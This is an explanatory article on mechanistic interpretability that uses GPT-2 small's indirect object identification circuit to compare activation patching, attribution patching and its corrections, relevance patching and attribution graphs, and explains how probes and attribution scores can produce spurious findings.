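# Automated Hypothesis Generation in Mechanistic Interpretability and the Validation of Attribution Methods

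## What is being explained, and how a search for explanations works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, including what its internal parts represent, what they do and how they combine. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's parameters, so nobody has a specification of the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into pieces, form a hypothesis about what each piece does, and test it. If the test fails, they revise the hypothesis or divide the network differently. For years people did nearly all of this by hand, usually for one narrow behaviour in one small model. Software can now produce hypotheses in bulk, which makes testing them the harder part.

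### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The higher a token's logit is relative to the others, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of what happens in between. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total for that token's position. Every layer reads from the total and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits.

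Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, reads mostly from the positions with high weight, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with high weight. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Because the outputs of both kinds of layer are added to the residual stream, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place, although later layers will then compute something different.

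An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream at each position has 768 numbers. These numbers can rarely be interpreted one at a time. Single neurons are not much easier to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in activation space, and can do so because only a few features are present at once.

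Researchers try to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned features. One widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features at each layer. The rewriting loses some information, and sometimes a lot. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers put an SAE with 16 million features inside GPT-4, and the model's predictions fell to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

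Heads, MLP layers, neurons, SAE features and directions are all components: parts of a model that a researcher can study alone.

### The running example: indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences that begin, for example, "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Since the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

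Their main measure is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John), which is positive when the model favours the right name. Over 100,000 prompts, the mean was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time. The measure ignores every other word. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so on average, about half of the probability went to other words.

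The explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three groups matter most for what follows:

- **Name Mover heads** act at the last token of the prompt. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to into the output.
- **S-Inhibition heads** (S for subject) sit a few layers earlier. They steer the Name Movers away from "John". When the researchers blocked this influence, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
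- **Backup Name Mover heads** do little of this copying until someone removes the Name Movers, and then take over. With every Name Mover gone, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still test new methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task because so much of the mechanism is already documented.

### Ablation, patching, probes and circuits

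Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much the model's performance drops. The crudest version sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name is present but removes the information about which name it is.

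Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of Italy is", saving an activation, and inserting it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city.

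A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. For IOI, a researcher could collect activations at the last token of many prompts, label each by whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and train the classifier on half of them. If it labels the other half correctly, the information can be decoded from the activations at that point in the network.

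A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. The full indirect object identification (IOI) circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, but Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLP layers running.

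### Three kinds of hypothesis

Statements about components tend to sound alike, and they need different evidence.

To test whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers ablate or patch it and see whether the behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers this way, by replacing each head's direct contribution to the output with its value from a prompt with other names and looking for large drops in the logit difference. Researchers also need to compare the effect on other behaviours, because some components are needed for any fluent text. Even a clean result supports less than people often conclude from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If editing an activation changes how often the chatbot refuses, then interventions at that place affect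 refusal under the tested conditions. This leaves open whether it is *the* refusal mechanism and whether the effect would hold for new prompts designed to get around refusals.

The claim "this activation encodes this property" can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that the property can be read from the activation, and a probe that succeeds on new data is enough to show this. The strong reading is that the model also uses the information. A probe cannot show this because, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, it can pick up incidental information from the input that the model never uses. Testing the strong reading requires intervening on the property itself. Wang and colleagues did this for the S-Inhibition heads, which could in principle pass on either the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. They built prompts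 that reversed one signal and kept the other, and found that both signals affected the Name Movers, but position had the larger effect.

Evidence that a component performs a particular operation has to show what it does with inputs other than those that suggested the idea. To test the claim that Name Mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed each name token through a head's weights, as if the head attended perfectly to that token, and checked whether the same name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95% of the time for all three Name Movers, and less than 20% for an average head.

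Several weaker kinds of evidence can agree without establishing which operation a component performs. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this on attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, ablating five heads damaged arithmetic with clock times far more than it damaged other tasks. Task information could be decoded from the heads, and restoring the leading head's original activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest that the head specifies which operation the model should carry out. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but an activation from a prompt asking for the *same* operation as the target raised it by 1.34. The patch had therefore moved general context and nothing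 specific to addition.

None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way passed. A transferable signal could still exist in these models, because the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the checks on the method's sensitivity worked only in settings that differ from the real one. The test is also narrower than the general question, since a head could help carry out addition without holding a portable instruction to add.

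*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) summarizes the problem as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". Published work often blurs these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments.

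### The search loop

An automated search for explanations has a proposer, which generates hypotheses, and a scorer, which gives each one a numerical score. The search keeps the hypotheses with high scores, or uses the scores to decide what to propose next. Validation then tests the remaining hypotheses against evidence that the search did not optimise for.

Proposers range from a plain list of every component to a language model that plans experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an experiment-planning agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives a head or MLP layer from a known circuit. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chooses the next experiments, such as patching between two prompts of its own design. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component.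 The language model that proposes the hypotheses also decides which one fits best, so the design has no separate scorer.

Most searches have a separate scorer, which must be fast because it runs on every candidate. Each activation patch requires a new run of the model, so patching many thousands of SAE features takes a lot of compute. Many searches therefore use a quicker attribution score, which estimates how much a component contributes to an output.

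The central difficulty is that a search selects the explanation that scores highest, whether or not it is true. If a false explanation scores slightly higher than a true one, a more thorough search is more likely to return the false one.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) provides a small example. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, and it got 79.7% right. (This is not comparable with the 99.3% above, because here the model had to produce the exact name, while Wang and colleagues only compared the two names with each other.) They then searched 24,576 SAE features at one layer for the one whose activation differed most between failures and successes. They scored each feature by Cohen's *d*, the difference between its two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. The top-scoring feature, with a very large *d*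 of 2.93, was one that a public catalogue labels as being about cryptographic keys.

The feature fired almost only on prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and the model failed 42 of those 45 prompts against 19 of the other 255. One possible explanation is that the word "keys" activates a concept from computer security, which disrupts the handling of names. If so, ablating the feature should raise accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but when Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated it, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The ablation covered one feature at one layer, so it rules out only the simplest version of this explanation. The researchers also repeated the search on five random samples of prompts. The model did badly on "keys" in all five, but this feature ranked first only in the original one. Another possible explanation is that the model often continues "the keys to" with "the", which exact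 matching counts as a failure.

The scorer correctly measured a real association between the feature and failure. The researchers had applied a strict statistical correction for testing 24,576 features at once, and the feature passed easily. Such a correction guards against coincidence, but it doesn't help when the scorer measures something other than what the hypothesis claims.

Scores based on interventions have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the Backup Name Movers and some other heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the fuller circuit's was off by 0.46, so a search that scored circuits on faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete one. The researchers distinguished the two with another test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and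 checking whether both changed in the same way. Even the fuller circuit failed that test when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove.

Méloux and colleagues argue that when the data fit many explanations equally well, the chance of landing on a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the hypotheses under consideration. Even without software, a researcher who tries one method after another until something works has run a search, and Eftekharizadeh holds that the eventual success is then not evidence. A validation test can also become part of the scorer if the researcher adjusts the search after a failure and then repeats the same test. As a safeguard, Eftekharizadeh developed each method on one part of the data, fixed the remaining choices on another, and analysed the last part once.

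## How attribution methods score a component

Most attribution scores estimate the result of an activation patch with less compute than running it, so the patch's actual result is the standard for judging them.

### The exact effect and its cost

Take two prompts that differ in one detail: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the comparison prompt. Let M be a number that summarises the output, such as logit(Mary) − logit(John). The effect of the patch is

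Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), where δ = a′ − a.

M(a) is the value on an ordinary run, and M(a + δ) is the value with the patch in place.

Researchers can patch in either direction, and the two directions give different scores when components are redundant. Suppose two heads each supply the right name, and either alone is enough. Replacing one head's activation with its value from the comparison prompt changes almost nothing, so both heads score near zero. Starting from the comparison prompt and restoring one head's original activation brings the right name back, so both heads score highly. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda considers restoration the stronger evidence because it shows that a single activation is enough to change the answer.

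Each patch needs one forward pass, a run of the model from input to output. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the total at about nk passes for n prompts and k components. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of one 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes.

### Attribution patching

Nanda's shortcut is to treat the model as linear near the original run. For a small change δ,

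M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ,

where the gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast M changes as each number in the activation changes. Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the attribution-patching estimate:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for every activation at once. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give all the differences δ. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four. For GPT-2 XL, this reduces the compute by a factor of about 30,000.

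Nanda proposed the method as a way to generate hypotheses. Researchers rank every component by its estimated effect, then run real patches on those at the top of the list. A component whose effect is underestimated may therefore never be checked, whereas an overestimate only leads to one unnecessary check.

The approximation is more accurate for some components than for others. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated effects with those of real patches on 100 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.98 for attention outputs, 0.75 for the residual stream and 0.20 for MLP outputs. Nanda had already seen the method fail on the residual stream. Each layer first normalises its input, rescaling it to a standard size, and swapping a whole residual-stream vector disturbs this step much more than swapping one head's output.

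Researchers often score connections, or edges, instead of components. An edge runs from the output of component u to the input of a later component v. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that these estimates were only weakly related to the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and about twice as large. As the activation for one badly overestimated edge moved in small steps towards its comparison value, the output followed a curve that flattened, while the estimate continued along the initial slope.

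### Saturation and the average gradient

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) illustrates this problem. It rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. A patch that moves x from 2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × (−2) = 0, and the component looks irrelevant even though the output depends entirely on it. If the patch moves x from 0 to 2 instead, the gradient at the starting point is 1 and the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2, twice the true effect of 1.

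An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token is in a similar flat region. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of failure in which attribution patching misses important components. One is cancellation, in which a component's positive effect along one route offsets its negative effect along another, so small errors in estimating either effect can be larger than the total.

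Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for scoring inputs, replaces the gradient at the starting point with its average along the straight path to the comparison value. Between 2 and 1 the gradient of f is 0, and between 1 and 0 it is 1. The average is therefore 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is the true effect. The full average always gives the true effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice a program samples only a few points on the path, which brings back some error. With samples at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8.

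A separate path for every edge would be expensive. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoided this with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, and average the gradient over m blends:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m.

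Here z and z′ are the embeddings of the original and comparison prompts, and zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on those prompts. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so scoring all the edges takes about five times as much computation as with EAP.

EAP-IG moves every activation along the path together, so its score does not estimate the effect of patching one edge alone. Suppose two redundant components each contribute 1 to the output min(x₁ + x₂, 1). Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the exact effect of each is 0. EAP-IG moves both at once, gets an average gradient of 0.5 and scores each at −0.5. This score is wrong as an estimate of activation patching, but it is arguably more useful than the exact effect for deciding which components belong in a circuit.

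That may help explain a puzzling result. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact edge effects, higher than EAP scores had on every task. But the errors of EAP-IG were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact one. Its circuits were still at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest for tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where EAP missed the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges had so many heads without input that nothing remained once Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts. On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, the circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching passed 0.8. EAP-IG scores also vary with the sample of prompts.

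### Correcting the estimate

Another approach is to keep the cheap estimate and calculate what it leaves out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives the first term with one extra backward pass per component, without building the matrix. This does not help for min(x, 1) at x = 2, because the second derivative there is also zero.

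Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component, whereas earlier fixes had focused on nonlinearity in the component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

The methods were compared by their average error on the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a share of the range of true effects. For IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 18%. One HVP correction reduced this to 12%, and splitting the correction into five steps reduced it to 3%, about the same as integrated gradients with a separate path for each head. The correction also raised the rank of one head that detects repeated words from 27th to 12th, closer to its rank of 7th by true effect.

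The gains are uneven. In the open model Pythia-410M, the IOI patches were so large that a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. No method did well on factual recall. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the error fell only from 52% to 41%, even with five steps.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, run real patches on a small sample of components and use the errors in those components' estimates to adjust the rest. On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so the method adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 real patches per layer, this left 17 to 26% less error than spending the same time checking the largest estimates. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction helps little when only the largest effects matter.

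Corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for IOI in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the difference δ but multiplies it by something other than the gradient. The forward passes stay the same. In the backward pass, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat some quantities as constants, using rules from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation:

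- In normalisation, the number that divides the vector is constant, so the step becomes linear.
- A common activation function in MLP neurons multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP holds Φ(x) constant.
- Some models multiply two signals together in a gate. RelP halves the gradient there, so that the same product does not count twice.

The same toy function, min(x, 1), shows why this can help. At x = 2, its output is 1, which is 0.5 times x. If we hold the 0.5 constant, the estimated effect of patching x to 0 is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is correct and takes a single backward pass. But this works only because the patch takes x to 0. If the patch takes x from 2 to 1 instead, the true effect is 0. The ordinary gradient gives 0, but this rule gives −0.5.

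On IOI, RelP often correlated much better with activation patching than attribution patching did. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching already worked well, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. RelP's correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, at 0.55 to 0.62, though they were still higher than attribution patching's. The experiments did not use an existing rule for attention that holds the attention weights constant. Correlation is a lenient test, because scores that are all three times too large would still correlate perfectly.

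### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features, rather than whole heads and layers, lead a model to one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder to get a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

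To study a particular prompt, they bring the replacement model closer to the original. At every layer and position they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each token) and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The effect of one feature on the input to another is then linear, and the edge between them is

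A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t),

the activation of feature s times the total weight of the paths from s to t. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Since the formula uses the whole activation, it implicitly compares the feature with its absence, and needs no second prompt.

These adjustments make the replacement model's output match the original exactly, even if the transcoder is bad. The differences that the researchers added back appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own. In graphs from the 10-million-feature transcoder, features and tokens supplied about 80% of the input to other nodes, weighted by importance. Only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. In one case, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the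 nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits what determines where the model attends. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to what made the model attend there. It would have the same problem with IOI, because the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend.

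Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they perturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way, the results were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over further layers. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe.

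### Three choices that change the score

Even an exact patch gives a score that depends on the output measure, what replaces the activation, and the comparison input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus on how to run these experiments.

A component's score depends on the **output measure**. Suppose a patch adds 1 to the logits of "Mary" and "John" only. The difference between the two logits does not change, so the component scores 0 on logit difference. But if "Mary" started with a probability of 49% and "John" with 1.4%, the probability of "Mary" rises to 71%, so the component has a positive score on probability. Both scores are correct because the component helps the model produce a name but does not help it choose between the two.

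The logit difference can also include effects unrelated to the task. Nanda noticed that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, compared with a total difference of about 3 in his example. Averaging over prompts with the names reversed cancels this bias.

A third option, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the original. It works for any task, but it is at its minimum of zero on the original run, so its gradient there is also zero and EAP would score every edge at 0. EAP-IG avoids this by using blended prompts. The choice of metric also affects which circuits a search returns. Hanna and colleagues found a large shortfall on IOI with the logit difference but not with KL divergence.

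**Type of ablation.** Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on another prompt chosen at random. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson instead use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that harms performance least. They argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but it can also "spoof" later layers by feeding them misleading or abnormal values.

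Li and Janson compared zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The ranking of components also depended on the method. Li and Janson used replacement with a matched prompt as a reference, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation but only 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation.

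Optimal ablation gives the lowest score by definition, and that score can understate what a component does. The constant that replaces the component's output cannot carry information about a particular prompt, but it can carry information common to all the prompts. If every prompt calls for a name, a component that only signals that the answer should be a name might therefore score close to zero.

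**Comparison input.** If a component has the same activation on both prompts, δ is zero and so is any patching score. In this section's example, changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" still leaves one name occurring twice. A head that detects only whether a name is repeated therefore has the same activation on both prompts and scores 0. Hanna and colleagues instead change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so that no name is repeated and the same head can receive a high score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) recommends that the comparison prompt differ only in the feature under study and keep the same form, length and tokenization. Otherwise, δ also includes incidental differences in wording.

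### Cost and accuracy compared

Compute limits which methods are practical on larger models. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with a separate path per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of 8 billion parameters or more, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for a single HVP correction. Their comparison covers 14 combinations of model and task. It omits RelP but includes GIM, a 2026 method that also modifies gradients and aims to find faithful circuits. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations, so a method designed to find good circuits can estimate individual effects poorly. *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, tested whether such tools help predict a model's decisions. RelP helped most, and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

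In the table, "top-five error" is Zhang and Wang's measure of error on the five largest effects.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost per pair of prompts | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effect of replacing one component | One forward pass per component | Exact, but redundant components can each score zero |
| Attribution patching | The same effect, from the gradient at the original run | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Top-five error of 7 to 69% (Zhang and Wang) |
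| EAP-IG | Importance of each edge as the whole input changes | About five times the cost of EAP | Correlation above 0.8 with exact effects, but errors not consistently smaller than EAP's (Hanna and colleagues) |
| Integrated gradients, one path per component | Effect of replacing one component | Ten backward passes per component at the tested setting | Top-five error of 3 to 64% (Zhang and Wang) |
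| HVP correction, five steps | Effect of replacing one component, with curvature | Ten backward passes per component | Top-five error of 3 to 64% (Zhang and Wang) |
| Correction from sampled patches | Effect of replacing one component | Attribution patching plus 256 real patches per layer | Total error of about 1% of total effects, for MLP neurons (Zhang and colleagues) |
| RelP | Effect of replacing one component, from a modified backward pass | Same as attribution patching | Correlation of 0.55 to 0.99 with exact effects on IOI (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) |
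| Attribution graph | Direct effects between features in a replacement model | Training a transcoder, then backward passes for each prompt (no second prompt) | 39% of influence on the output starts at error nodes; attention patterns unexplained (Ameisen and colleagues) |

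## How attribution scores and probes produce spurious findings

A researcher can catch errors in a low-compute estimate of a patch's effect by running the patch. That check does not catch false conclusions drawn from accurate measurements.

### Structure that training did not create

An untrained network has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be wrong. Méloux and colleagues used this as a test by giving BERT random weights and running it on 300 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for correlations between the labels and the main axes of variation at every layer. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

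The correlations are easily explained by chance. About one comparison in 20 passes that threshold by luck, and Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the standard correction for multiple comparisons to show what a careless analysis produces. The probe, however, probably picked up something real about the text. Even with random weights, the network gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence carries a trace of its words, and a classifier can learn from the labels that the trace of "awful" goes with a bad review. In that case, the probe learned about sentiment even though the network had not. In a larger run with 1,000 sentences, probes on the trained BERT easily beat guessing at every layer, but a statistical test found no significant difference between them and probes on 20 randomised copies.

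The problem is older than research on language models. Saliency maps mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Méloux and colleagues cite an early example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights and found that some popular methods still produced plausible maps. A bird's outline is in the photograph whether or not the network uses it, so a map that traces the outline can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if the network ignores the outline.

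Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model described what the feature responds to, then judged from the description alone whether the highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. Scores then fell to near chance, so the metric can produce low results.

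The random networks' features tended to respond to one token or a handful, so descriptions such as "fires on this word" were accurate. Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed narrow in random models. A high score is therefore evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that training produced the feature. However, the scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer language models and in transformers trained on chess.

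### Information that the model encodes but does not use

Trained networks also hold information that plays no part in the behaviour under study. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes this easy to see. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

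A probe on h₁ reads x perfectly, yet h₁ has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. The same thing happens in a large model when information lies along a direction that later layers do not use for the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a case from Konrad and colleagues in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a prompt from a language model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The direction that encoded the framing was nearly orthogonal to the one that determined the verdicts.

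In 2022, *Much Easier Said Than Done* found only a weak relationship between the individual units that probes rank as most important in four image classifiers and the units whose ablation reduces performance. Ablating highly selective units caused small drops in performance, and only in some cases. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity was a better predictor of the effect of ablation.

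Researchers use control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself. They train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also gets 90% on the random categories, it can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so the 95% is weak evidence about the model.

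High selectivity doesn't answer the main question. A linear probe on h₁ would be selective, since it can read x but not an arbitrary labelling of x. A probe on the random BERT would probably be selective too. If the researcher shuffled the labels of the reviews, a probe trained on them would do no better than chance on new reviews, so a probe trained on the real labels would look selective even though the network is untrained.

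Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can recover. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from every activation, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover the property. The model then continues from the edited activations. If its behaviour changes more than it does after removing equally many random directions, that is evidence that it uses the property. The method gives the right answer on h₁, because erasing h₁ leaves y unchanged.

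Erasing a property to test whether a model uses it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Erasure also removes whatever is correlated with the property. If the negative reviews in a dataset are longer, removing sentiment removes some information about length, and any change in behaviour could come from either loss. If behaviour does not change, the model may still use the property, because the information may remain in a form that a linear probe cannot read or in another copy elsewhere in the model.

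### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose a model's output is max(a, b), with a = b = 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A search that ablates one component at a time will discard both, although together they account for the entire output.

Using the gradient can make the error worse. Let a be 1.1 and b be 1. The output now follows a alone, so the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. Attribution patching therefore estimates that removing a will lower the output by 1.1 and that b is irrelevant, which makes a look like the whole cause. Exact patching finds almost no effect from either component, since removing a lowers the output by only 0.1.

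Patching in the other direction, by restoring one value at a time from a = b = 0, gives both components a high score. But restoration fails when the output needs both components, as with min(a, b), where restoring one has no effect and removing one takes the output to 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the general rule that restoration finds all the components of a parallel, OR-like circuit, while corruption finds all the components of a serial, AND-like one. Researchers rarely know in advance which kind of circuit they have, so there is good reason to patch in both directions.

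In real models, some components, like the Backup Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, take over only after an ablation. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect" in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. When this happens, the drop in performance measures only the loss that other components don't make up for, which can be far smaller than what the ablated component normally contributes.

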